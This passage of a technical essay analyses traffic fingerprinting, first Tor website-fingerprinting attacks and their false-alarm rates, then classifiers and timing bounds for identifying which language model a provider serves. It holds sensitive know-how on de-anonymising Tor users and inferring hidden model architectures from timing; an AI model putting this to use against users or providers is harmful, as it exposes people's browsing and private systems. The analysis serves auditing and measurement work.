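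A round trip to the guard took about 223 milliseconds from Australia and 68 from Canada. To check that timing was the cause, Shadbeh and colleagues trained on traces from both computers, then added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds between cells in the monitored test traces. Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell by about 0.03, only because the delays pushed some cells past the time limit. Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from about 0.98 to 0.31.

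Shadbeh and colleagues conclude that classifiers that ignore timing cope better with changes in the network. The evidence is strong for Deep Fingerprinting, but that is the only one of the five classifiers that ignores timing. Tik-Tok uses timing and lost just 0.06 in the delay test, so how a classifier uses timing also seems to matter. Ignoring timing doesn't help with every kind of change, either. On traces recorded six months after training, Deep Fingerprinting's recall dropped from 0.95 to 0.58, while Robust Fingerprinting's was still 0.67.

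Conflux, a feature Tor introduced to reduce congestion, splits a page load over two circuits, which also hides much of the traffic from the guard but not from the user's internet provider. With traffic from only one of the two circuits, Deep Fingerprinting detected 29% of monitored visits.

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why the attack succeeded here but failed for Cherubin and colleagues: the move from exit to guard distorts traces, a domain is a vaguer target than a page, and some sites in the earlier study had as few as ten training traces. They doubt that the distortion was the main cause, because a later study corrected for it and still got poor results. They can't separate the effects of the other two without the data that Cherubin and colleagues destroyed.

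Another difference favours the attacker. In the 2026 experiment, an automated browser produced the monitored visits in both training and testing. The false alarms come from real traffic and are therefore realistic, but the recall was measured on automated visits, and real users open several tabs, click away before a page has loaded and follow links. When Cherubin and colleagues trained on automated visits and tested on real ones, average precision was 0.03. Part of that failure may be due to labelling visits by domain, since a real visitor to a site often opens a page that the crawler never loaded. Shadbeh and colleagues acknowledge that testing on real, well-labelled visits to monitored pages is the next step. Until someone does it, 0.922 is best read as the recall for a clean load of a known page.

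### From ten to one to a thousand to one

Even if the recall is right, the precision of 0.956 applies only at r = 10. The formula gives the precision at other values of r once the false-positive rate is known, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. The simplest way is to assume that there are no wrong positives, so that WPR = 0. Then

0.956 = 0.922 / (0.922 + 10·FPR)

10·FPR = 0.922/0.956 − 0.922 ≈ 0.0424

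FPR ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%

At r = 1,000, with the same recall and false-positive rate,

r-precision = 0.922 / (0.922 + 1,000 × 0.00424) ≈ 0.922 / 5.16 ≈ 0.18

Suppose the users behind a guard make 1,000 visits to monitored pages and a million visits to other pages. The classifier raises 922 correct alarms and about 4,240 false ones, so more than four out of five alarms are false.

The assumption about wrong positives makes little difference. Shadbeh and colleagues also report a precision of 0.987 at r = 1. Together, the two precisions imply a wrong-positive rate of about 0.9% and a false-positive rate of about 0.34%, which give a precision of about 21% at 1,000 to 1.

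Deep Fingerprinting could do better than both figures. A classifier gives each match a score, and the observer decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Shadbeh and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall at r = 10, but an observer looking for rarer visits would set it higher. At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, the classifier's combined rate of missed and misnamed visits was still below 25% for more than 71% of the monitored pages. If overall recall were 0.75 at that threshold, precision at 1,000 to 1 would be about 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60%, ignoring wrong positives.

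Wang's 2020 work extends this idea. One of its methods accepts an alarm only if the best match is clearly better than the next few candidates. Applied to k-fingerprinting, it raised precision at r = 1,000 from 0.024 to at least 0.86, while recall fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4. The precision figure is a lower bound because the classifier raised no false alarms on 80,000 unmonitored pages, which doesn't prove that its false-positive rate is zero. By Wang's statistical method, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 20,000, which would still matter at r = 1,000.

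These were laboratory traces from one machine, and most of the unmonitored pages looked quite different from the monitored ones. When Wang monitored 100 Wikipedia articles and used other Wikipedia articles as the open world, precision at r = 1,000 was 0.008 even with the stricter rule. Rejecting doubtful matches helps little if many unmonitored pages look nearly the same as a monitored one.

An observer can also look where the base rate is higher. Onion services are sites reachable only through Tor, and they include whistleblowing platforms. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) points out that an observer can first separate connections to onion services from other Tor traffic. That leaves far fewer possible sites than on the whole web, so a visit to any particular one is less rare.

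Repeated observation also helps an observer find people who visit monitored pages regularly. Wang simulated an observer who watches 1,000 page loads from each user. With the stricter rule, the observer identified 63% of users who made two monitored visits and 99% of those who made ten, and accused no one falsely. The 63% is close to the 64% expected (1 − 0.6²) if each visit has a 40% chance of raising an alarm and one alarm is enough to identify a user. Without the stricter rule, the observer wrongly accused between 25% and 43% of innocent users, depending on how rare the monitored visits were.

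The calculation assumes that errors on different page loads are independent, but people return to the same pages. If the traffic from a news site someone reads every morning resembles that of a monitored page, each visit could cause a false alarm, and further observation would make the observer more confident in the mistake.

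## How well traffic identifies the model that is answering

Unlike Tor traffic, a streamed answer from a language model often reveals packet sizes as well as timing. Researchers have identified the model behind a stream with scores of about 70% to 98%, but each classifier chose from a short list of models it had been trained on.

### Speed and text

A model's speed can help identify it. For each new token, the hardware has to read most of the model's weights from memory and work through its layers in turn, so larger models tend to take longer between tokens. Alhazbi and colleagues measured this interval for 16 small open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running on the same consumer graphics card. The average ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama to 9.9 milliseconds for the largest Gemma, and it generally grew with size within each family.

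A model's size can't be inferred directly from its speed, though. One of IBM's Granite models has 3 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of them for each token. It took 7.2 milliseconds per token, almost as long as the 8.0 milliseconds taken by the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Granite.

The other source of evidence is the text, together with the software that sends it. Two models given the same prompt produce answers that differ in wording, length and formatting. They may also split the same word into different tokens. If the server sends each piece of text in its own message, these differences change the packet sizes. The serving software also adds its own wrapper to the text and controls how many tokens it sends at once.

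Speculative decoding affects both the timing and the size of packets. Carlini and Nasr (2024) report in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that it can double a model's speed. The large model verifies correctly guessed tokens in parallel, as *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes, so several can leave together in one larger packet.

### Sixteen small models and ten commercial ones

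Alhazbi and colleagues first checked how much of the timing pattern remains after the stream crosses a network. They ran the 16 small models on a machine in Qatar and recorded the streams on that machine, then from another machine on the local network, and then from Sweden through a Cloudflare tunnel. The table shows the average gap for four of the models, with the standard deviation after the ±. The first column shows gaps between tokens, and the other two show gaps between packets.

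| Model | Same machine (ms) | Local network (ms) | Qatar to Sweden (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 6.1 | 81 ± 126 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 6.0 | 124 ± 184 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

The local network hardly changed the averages, but individual gaps became roughly ten times as variable, as one would expect from jitter.

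Jitter can't explain the much longer average gaps in Sweden. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute them to internet conditions in general, but their figures suggest that the server or the tunnel put many tokens in each packet. For 15 of the 16 models, the average gap grew by a factor of between 17 and 21. A slow connection would have held all the models to about the same pace, whereas putting something like 17 to 21 tokens in each packet would lengthen the gaps by a similar factor for fast and slow models.

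In the table, the average gap in Sweden still increases with model size, but the spread is larger than the average, so a single gap is almost no help in identifying the model. Alhazbi and colleagues concluded that simple timing comparisons wouldn't work over the internet. They also trained a neural network directly on the packet times and sizes, but it memorised its training data and didn't learn to recognise new traces.

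What worked better was to summarise the traffic first. They moved a half-second window along each recording in steps of a tenth of a second and calculated 36 features in each window. These include the packet rate, the average gap, the correlation between a packet's size and the gap that follows it, and several measures of regularity. One of them is burstiness:

(σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap in the window and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly even gaps score −1, and a stream of short gaps broken by long pauses approaches 1. With the overall figures from the table, the smallest Llama would score about −0.73 on its own machine and 0.28 in Sweden.

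The classifier is a recurrent neural network that processes the sequence of windows in both directions, with an attention mechanism that gives some moments more weight than others. The researchers rescaled each sample separately to reduce the effect of differences in network conditions. On new recordings made in Sweden, most of the 16 small models had F1 scores above 0.85. The Phi models, which closely resemble each other, scored about 0.6 to 0.7.

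They then trained the same kind of classifier on ten commercial models: three from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus and Haiku) and four from Mistral. They recorded about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model for training. For each of three tests, they made new recordings of 1,000 seconds under changed conditions.

| Test condition | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
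| A different day | 85% |
| A different network (trained in Qatar, tested in Sweden) | 74% |
| Through a virtual private network (VPN) with a server in Germany | 71% |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The weighted version averages the ten models' F1 scores, with each weighted by its model's share of the test samples. Random guessing among ten models would score around 10%, so a good deal of identifying information gets through even over a VPN.

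The results are less encouraging for someone who suspects a substitution, because the classifier mostly confused models from the same company, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4, or Mistral Large 2 with Mistral Nemo. A provider that wants to save money without visibly changing the style of its answers has good reason to choose a cheaper model from the same family. When the network changed, the classifier's performance fell most on GPT-4o mini.

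The researchers also used the companies' chat websites rather than their APIs. Each company has its own website and servers, so the classifier could have distinguished Claude from GPT-4o partly by recognising the site. This is less of a problem when comparing models from the same company, but those comparisons produced most of the errors.

Another limitation is that the network took in 128 consecutive windows for each decision, which at these settings cover about 13 seconds, and a short answer may finish sooner. The samples also overlapped heavily, because each began only 0.4 seconds after the one before. A 1,000-second recording has room for only about 75 samples that don't overlap, so the scores rest on less independent evidence than the number of samples suggests.

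The 36 features include packet sizes, although Alhazbi and colleagues present the work as a study of token rhythm. They didn't test the commercial models on timing alone, so the 85% can't be credited to rhythm.

### Sixty thousand answers from one server

Pouryousef and colleagues did separate the sources of evidence, in the largest study so far. They ran ten open models, each with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, on their own server with two NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, and sent every prompt to every model in 100 fresh sessions, for 60,000 interactions in total. The same server ran the models and captured the packets, so internet jitter was unlikely to distort the timing.

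The researchers calculated 176 statistics for each trace, covering packet sizes, directions, timing, bursts and order, and dropped eight that never varied. They used the other 168 to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. To make sure it wasn't just recognising particular prompts, they tested it on prompts that weren't in the training data.

The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class:

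BA = (1/C) × Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

C is the number of models, TPᵢ is the number of traces from model i that the classifier names correctly, and FNᵢ is the number it assigns to another model. Balanced accuracy prevents a common class from dominating the score. Suppose 910 of 1,000 traces come from one model and ten come from each of nine others. A classifier that always names the common model is right 91% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 10%, because its recall is 100% for one model and zero for the other nine. In Pouryousef and colleagues' data, every model appears equally often, so balanced and ordinary accuracy are practically the same. Neither measures the share of alarms that would be correct if substitution were rare.

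This was a closed-world test, as the paper states, and every trace came from one of the ten models.

#### What the classifier relied on

To find out which features mattered, the researchers divided them into six families. They trained the classifier on each family alone, and then on the other five together. This experiment used one recording for each pair of model and prompt, 600 traces in total. With all the features, the classifier's accuracy was 95.7%.

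| Feature family | Number of features | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Burst features alone did almost as well as all 168 features together, and they were the only family whose removal clearly made the results worse. The small gains from removing some other families are probably noise, since one percentage point is six traces.

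But the burst features summarise both packet size and timing, because they record how many bytes each burst contains, how long it lasts and how far it is from the next. The burst family is also much bigger than the others, which gives it an advantage when each family is tested alone. The table shows that packet sizes and timing add little once the classifier has the burst features, but it doesn't show whether the bursts' sizes in bytes or their durations matter more.

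#### Bits of leakage

A second analysis addresses that question. It borrows a method from website fingerprinting to estimate how much information the features contain about the model, whatever classifier is used. The quantity is called mutual information:

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

H(M) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which model is answering before anyone looks at the traffic, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the features X. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates, so identifying one of ten such candidates takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and no feature can reveal more than that.

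Pouryousef and colleagues used only features of the server's responses here. The number of bytes in each burst gave an estimated 3.02 bits of information about which model was answering, leaving 0.30 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.30 ≈ 1.2 equally likely models. The gaps between arriving packets gave 1.68 bits, leaving 1.64, equivalent to about three models. A classifier was correct 86.9% of the time with burst bytes and 59.4% with the gaps. The figures are approximate because the method treats the features as independent of one another within each model.

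Timing was clearly the weaker evidence, even on a recording with almost no network noise. The typical gap was about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model, but the models' ranges overlapped.

Packet sizes identified the model with 23% accuracy in this analysis, compared with 87.8% in the previous one. The previous analysis used packets travelling in both directions, so some of its accuracy may have come from the customer's own requests. An API request normally includes the model's name, and a longer name makes a longer request. Request length would not help detect substitution, because a cheated customer's request still names the advertised model.

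The burst figures are open to a similar doubt, because the smallest response burst has eight different sizes across the ten models. Either three models share one size, or two pairs of models each share a size. If each model's smallest burst never varied in size, that size would give 2.85 bits of information about which model is answering in the first case and 2.92 in the second, so it alone could account for most of the 3.02 bits.

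Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the size reflects how the serving software streams or ends an answer, or the metadata it attaches. The model's name could plausibly affect the size, since streamed messages often include it. The ten models' names, as printed in the paper, have exactly eight different lengths. Three names are 20 characters long, including those of Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that account for most of the classifier's errors. The paper doesn't give the contents of the messages or the exact names the server used, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, some of the 97.7% comes from a label that a dishonest provider would fill in with the advertised name.

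Pouryousef and colleagues draw a different conclusion from two more of the ten models, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B. Both have the same architecture and size, but the second has had further training on scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised them with 100% and 96.7% recall, respectively. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two models write, and call the result a fingerprint of the whole serving system, not of the architecture. If they are right about the cause, traffic could expose a fine-tuned copy that runs at the same speed as the original. But the two names also differ in length by seven characters, which could explain the result instead.

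#### More candidates and different prompts

Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty. The drop is modest given that random guessing would fall from 20% to 5%, but the error rate rose from 1.5% to 7.8%. With a smaller set of 35 features, based on overall timing and packet sizes, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%.

Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. The starting accuracy was lower than in the other experiments, and the researchers divided the prompts differently here. The classifier must have relied on features that depend on the request or the answer as well as on the length of the model's name, because the name stays the same when the prompt changes.

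They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5, against the same 93.2% baseline.

These changes are a bigger problem for a network observer than for a customer, who can avoid much of the loss by sending the same prompts at the same temperature to both the suspected provider and a reference endpoint.

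### Inferring the architecture from timing

Both studies match a trace against examples from known models. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) instead infer what sort of model would produce the observed timing. Their attacks, called LeakyLMs, use only token timing measured through remote APIs.

One attack detects whether the provider runs the model with speculative decoding and estimates the draft model's context length, which is how much text the draft model can take into account. Once a conversation exceeds that length, the draft model presumably guesses less well and the stream slows down. Majidi and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used speculative decoding with a draft context of about 128,000 tokens.

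The other attack estimates the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate each token to earlier ones) and the hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). The researchers built a detailed mathematical model of how long NVIDIA processors take to generate a token, given the architecture and the hardware. They then searched for the architectures whose predicted timing best matched the measurements. For Llama models, a nearly correct architecture was among the ten best guesses more than 90% of the time.

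An audit could use this without recording traces from the advertised model if the developer has published the model's architecture. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80, so a good estimate would tell them apart. But a list of ten guesses is weak evidence of substitution if it includes both the advertised architecture and a likely substitute. A fine-tuned copy would pass the audit because it has the same architecture as the original. A quantised copy also has the same architecture but often runs faster, so its timing could resemble that of a smaller model.

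In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine timing with information that only a customer can get. Their method, NightVision, needs the API to return the probability the model gave each token it chose. A model computes its scores for all possible next tokens from one list of numbers, whose length is the hidden size. Scores collected over many prompts therefore vary in only about that many independent ways, and NightVision estimates the hidden size by counting those ways. It then estimates the number of layers and parameters from the time to first token, because the server must pass the whole prompt through every layer before it answers.

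Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about 53% on average. With an error of that size, the estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from 33 to 107 billion. The method might detect a 70-billion-parameter model sold as a 405-billion one, but not a 7-billion model sold as a 9-billion one.

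NightVision is also expensive. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. The timing measurements take only 10 million of those tokens, or $10, but they depend on an estimate of the hidden size, which takes the rest of the tokens.

### Unknown models and real substitutions

None of these experiments included a provider that advertised one model and served another. Alhazbi and colleagues describe a deceptive reseller as their motivation, but all their test traffic came from services they assumed were honest. Pouryousef and colleagues ran every model under its own label. LeakyLMs and NightVision estimate a model's characteristics but do not compare them with what the provider advertises.

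The two classifier studies also did not test an open world, in which a provider can substitute a model that the auditor has never recorded, such as a private fine-tuned copy or a model released last week. A closed-world classifier would assign that model's traffic to the nearest model on its list. If that was the advertised model, the customer would be falsely reassured. If it was a different one, the classifier would correctly flag a substitution but name the wrong substitute. It might also flag an honest provider that had only changed its serving software.

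Researchers who study the returned text already run tests of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed answers from an advertised model and a substitute in known proportions. For pairs of commercial models different enough to test, their audit caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. They also included substitutes missing from the audit's library. *API-TAIL* sets its alarm threshold using several legitimate configurations of the advertised model, so that ordinary differences between honest providers are less likely to trigger it. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues simulated substitution rates from 10% to 100%. Their test flagged every mixture in which either of two weak substitutes supplied at least a quarter of the answers.

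No published traffic study appears to have done anything similar by December 2026. The closest is by Lin and colleagues, who coarsely timed requests at commercial gateways but couldn't know which model had really answered.

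## Whether the fingerprint belongs to the model or to the deployment

Suppose a customer's traffic looks the same for months and then changes overnight. Before accusing the provider of substitution, the customer would have to establish four things:

- The new traces differ from the old ones by more than chance.
- The difference comes from the provider's server, not from the network or the prompts.
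- The server is running a different model, not the same model in a different way.
- The provider had promised not to make that change.

The traffic classifiers' high scores are evidence only that different models can produce different traces. Pouryousef and colleagues ran all their models on one server, and Alhazbi and colleagues ran their 16 small models on one graphics card, so the model was almost the only thing that varied. With commercial providers, the hardware, software and load also change.

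### Prompts and dates that change the timing

The customer's prompts can alter the speed of a stream. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program that checks whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release took equally long for both. Preview versions from the following winter were 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. Speculative decoding would have this effect, but Carlini and Nasr couldn't tell which technique OpenAI had introduced.

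If a company's staff switched from programming to routine paperwork, its tokens could therefore arrive up to twice as fast even though the model hadn't changed. Sending the same prompts every time would rule out this explanation for a change in speed.

Even with fixed prompts, old recordings can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained a classifier to distinguish two prompts by the timing of the answers, then tested it repeatedly for a month. It continued to work on two Claude 3 models and slowly got worse on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked well for about a month before its accuracy suddenly dropped to that of random guessing. They suspect that OpenAI changed how it served the model. OpenAI might also have changed the model itself, and it's impossible to tell which from the timing alone.

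The time to first token can also change if the server reuses its work on an earlier prompt that began the same way. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, describes an audit from late 2024 that found this kind of caching at 8 of 17 API providers. Seven of the eight shared the cache between users, so one user's request could shorten another's wait.

### Five changes a provider can make

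Suppose that the customer has ruled out the network and the prompts. Something on the server has changed, and the table gives five possibilities.

| What changed | Does the timing change? | Does the text change? | Has the provider cheated the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new hardware | Yes, sometimes enormously | Hardly | No, unless it promised particular hardware or a particular speed |
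| Same weights, heavier load | Yes | Hardly | No, unless it promised a speed |
| Quantised copy | Usually faster on the same hardware | Slightly | Only if it promised a higher precision |
| Fine-tuned copy with the same architecture | Little or not at all | Yes | Yes, unless it disclosed the change |
| Different model of equal speed | Not on average | Yes | Yes, unless it disclosed the change |

Timing is most likely to change in the two cases that give the customer the least reason to complain, but it may not change at all when the provider replaces the model.

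#### New hardware

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis sends the same prompts to many hosts of an open model and records how fast the tokens arrive. Its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, a comparison from 2026, has speeds for 17 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also runs three tests of ability at most of the endpoints and compares the results with those of a reference endpoint. Six of them show how little speed and accuracy have to do with each other:

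| Endpoint | Tokens per second | Accuracy relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 33 | 98% |
| DeepInfra, standard | 45 | 97% |
| DeepInfra, Turbo | 180 | 84% |
| Google | 423 | 72% |
| SambaNova | 710 | 98% |
| Cerebras | 1,851 | 87% |

The fastest endpoint was 56 times as fast as the slowest. Among the 16 models that Alhazbi and colleagues ran on the same graphics card, the fastest was only 3.4 times as fast as the slowest. A customer who moved from CoreWeave to SambaNova would have received tokens more than 20 times as fast from a model that did equally well on the tests.

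SambaNova and Cerebras design their own chips, which probably explains much of their lead, but the comparison can't separate the effect of hardware from the effects of software and load. In *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reports that the time for a typical benchmark task, including the wait for the first token, ranged from 0.9 minutes at Cerebras to 16.6 at Together AI and 86 at DeepInfra. DeepInfra's figure is probably inflated, because 31.6% of requests there failed and Artificial Analysis counts a failure as a speed of zero.

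Speed can also change without new chips. The vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source serving program, reports that combining several computing steps let its server handle 10% more requests with the same Qwen 3.5 model. Developers may also sell one model at two speeds. Simon Willison noted on his blog that in February 2026 Anthropic was charging extra for a "fast mode" of its best model.

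#### Heavier load

A server generates tokens for many customers at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* explains that adding more users to a GPU makes each user's tokens arrive more slowly. Load depends on more than the number of requests that arrive.

In *When Bursty Traffic Makes LLM Inference Faster*, Van de Groenendaal kept the model, hardware and average number of requests the same and changed only how requests were spaced. When they arrived in clumps instead of at ordinary random intervals, the mean time per token fell from 70 to 30 milliseconds.

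A server reads new prompts and generates tokens for answers already in progress. When it does both in the same step, the step takes longer and delays the next token for everyone waiting. When requests arrived at random, 71% of tokens came from steps that only generated tokens, which took 26 milliseconds on average. The other 29% came from mixed steps, which took 157 milliseconds. When requests arrived in clumps, 88% of tokens came from generation-only steps, and both kinds of step were faster.

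These figures are for one nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B. In other tests on a model of a different design, clumping stopped helping after an update to the software that handles attention. So other customers' habits can more than halve the gap between tokens, but this effect may depend on the version of one software library.

Repeated measurements can help identify changes caused by load, which rises and falls during the day. If the stream is slow at noon and back to normal at midnight, the provider probably hasn't changed the model. But a lasting change could be due to new hardware as easily as to a new model.

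#### A quantised copy

The customer will notice the extra speed of a quantised copy only if the provider keeps the same hardware. A provider that wants to save money could run the smaller copy on fewer GPUs and deliver tokens at the old speed.

The text changes too, but tests can't always detect the change. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared a 16-bit version of a small Qwen3 model with a 4-bit copy. With one kind of test question, 42% of queries exposed the copy, and 37% still did after the researchers removed features related to length and format. With another kind, only the length of the answers exposed it.

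DeepInfra's Turbo endpoint, which may run a quantised copy, was four times as fast as its standard one and scored 13 points lower. A customer who deliberately chose Turbo received the endpoint it had selected. The comparison doesn't give the reason for the lower score. For another model, Llama 3.3 70B, Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* labels the Turbo endpoint as using FP8, an eight-bit format. Such labels are still incomplete, and the company's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes full disclosure of quantisation as something the company is working towards.

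#### A fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not how many there are or how the model uses them. The hardware does the same work for each token, so the gaps between tokens should stay the same. One exception is speculative decoding, where a draft model that matches the original well may predict the fine-tuned copy's tokens correctly less often, which would slow the stream down.

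A network observer would therefore have to rely mainly on packet sizes, which depend on the text. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier separated two models with the same Qwen3-14B architecture, but their different names might explain that result.

#### A different model of equal speed

Very different models can run at nearly the same speed. Artificial Analysis measured Llama 3.3 70B at 130 tokens per second on Microsoft's Azure and gpt-oss-120b at 125 on Fireworks. A model's total parameter count is also a poor guide to its speed. According to the news item *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. For a single stream, it therefore reads less from memory per token than a dense 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision.

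A dishonest provider could also match the speed on purpose by adding delays. The customer would then have to find evidence in the text, or perhaps in finer timing patterns that the provider had failed to copy.

### What the smallest burst might contain

Packet sizes could reveal changes that timing misses. But the most distinctive size in Pouryousef and colleagues' data was that of the smallest response burst, and it may depend only on the length of the model's name. The wording of the answers probably did not determine this size, because it was constant across at least the middle half of each model's traces even though the prompts ranged from summaries to mathematics problems.

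The match between the eight burst sizes and the eight lengths of the models' names is weak evidence by itself. The names are 10 to 25 characters long, and ten names with random lengths in that range would have seven or eight different lengths on average.

The classifier's errors are mixed evidence. The two models it most often confused have names of the same length, but Typhoon2-8B-Instruct's name is also that length, and the paper doesn't report the same confusion for that model.

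The role of the name is only a hypothesis until it is tested, which should be easy because Pouryousef and colleagues have released their code and data. If the server used the names as printed, the smallest burst for AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B should be 15 bytes larger than the one for XtraGPT-3B, because its name is 15 characters longer. If the burst contains the name more than once, the difference should be a multiple of 15. A more direct test would be to serve all ten models under the same name and see whether the eight sizes become one.

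If the hypothesis is right, this part of the fingerprint would fail in a real audit, because a dishonest provider would send the advertised name. An honest provider could set off a false alarm by changing a label from "gpt-oss-120b" to "openai/gpt-oss-120b", which adds seven bytes wherever the name appears. If every message repeats the name, it adds bytes to all of them, so removing the smallest burst from the classifier's features wouldn't solve the problem.

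Customers can avoid this problem by decrypting the messages and measuring only the text. A network observer sees the total size, and the text may be a small part of it. Carlini and Nasr found that Anthropic's server put each of Claude 3's tokens in its own 150-byte object and sometimes sent several objects in one packet. Packet sizes therefore rose in clear steps, which showed how many tokens each packet held. Using these counts to correct the timing data raised their accuracy in distinguishing two prompts from 60% to 100%.

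Their correction makes the timing much easier to use, but the 150-byte wrapper and the grouping of tokens come from Anthropic's serving software and could stay the same if that software served a different model.

### Speeds that a model can't reach

Timing can sometimes show that a provider's description of its service is false. In ordinary decoding, the hardware must read every active weight from memory at least once to generate a token. Van de Groenendaal notes that this stage is generally limited by memory, not by arithmetic. The time per token therefore has a lower limit:

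t ≥ (A × b) / (n × B)

A is the number of active parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, n is the number of GPUs and B is the rate at which each GPU reads its memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. It runs on eight GPUs that each read 3.35 terabytes per second, the rated speed of NVIDIA's H100 in its standard server version. Then

t ≥ (70 billion × 2 bytes) / (8 × 3.35 TB/s) = 140 GB / 26.8 TB/s ≈ 5.2 ms

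which is at most 191 tokens per second for each customer. Serving several customers together doesn't raise this limit. The server can read the weights once and generate a token for everyone, but each customer still has to wait for the whole reading. Real servers are slower than the limit because they also read stored data about each conversation and pass results between GPUs.

If a stream runs faster than 191 tokens per second, at least one of the assumptions is false. A slower stream is not evidence either way, because any model can run slowly.

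The customer should divide the number of tokens in the answer by the total time from sending the request to receiving the last token. Measuring only a short stretch of the stream can mislead, because the network or server may hold tokens back and release them together. Over the whole request, such delays can only make the model look slower. The prompt should also be new, because some systems store whole answers and reuse them for similar questions.

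#### How the limit loosens

The calculation requires knowing the provider's hardware, the numerical precision it uses and whether it uses speculative decoding. Providers often don't disclose these, and each can raise the limit. With speculative decoding, reading the large model's weights once can produce several tokens. The table is based on an average of two tokens per reading and leaves out the time the draft model takes.

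| How a provider might run a 70-billion-parameter model | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 16 bits, eight GPUs at 3.35 TB/s each | 191 |
| The same GPUs, 8 bits | 383 |
| The same GPUs, 4 bits | 766 |
| The same GPUs, 16 bits, two tokens per reading | 383 |
| 16 bits, eight GPUs at 8 TB/s each | 457 |
| 4 bits, eight GPUs at 8 TB/s each, two tokens per reading | 3,657 |

Two hosts exceed the limit in the first row. Artificial Analysis measured Llama 3.3 70B at 297 tokens per second on Groq and 291 on SambaNova. These speeds don't suggest substitution, because both companies run the model on their own chips, which have a different limit from H100s. A customer who didn't know which hardware a reseller was using could easily mistake the same speed for evidence of a smaller model.

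The limit is even less useful for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. At eight bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters take up 49 gigabytes, so the eight H100s could read them about 547 times per second, but the reported speed is 78 tokens per second. The full model wouldn't fit in the memory of eight H100s, so a provider would need more GPUs, which would raise the limit further.

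Speed doesn't necessarily reveal a cheaper substitute either. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 16 gigabytes, which limits it to 209 tokens per second on a single H100, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter model on eight. A provider that substituted the smaller model to save money would probably use fewer GPUs, and the speed might then look normal without any deliberate delay.

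The limit is most useful for very large models that use all their parameters for every token. At eight bits per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could produce at most 66 tokens per second on eight H100s, or 132 if it produced two tokens each time it read the parameters from memory. If a provider says it uses that setup but the customer receives 150 tokens per second, the description is wrong. The provider might be using fewer bits, faster hardware or better speculative decoding than it said, or running a smaller model.

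#### Estimating the architecture has the same problem

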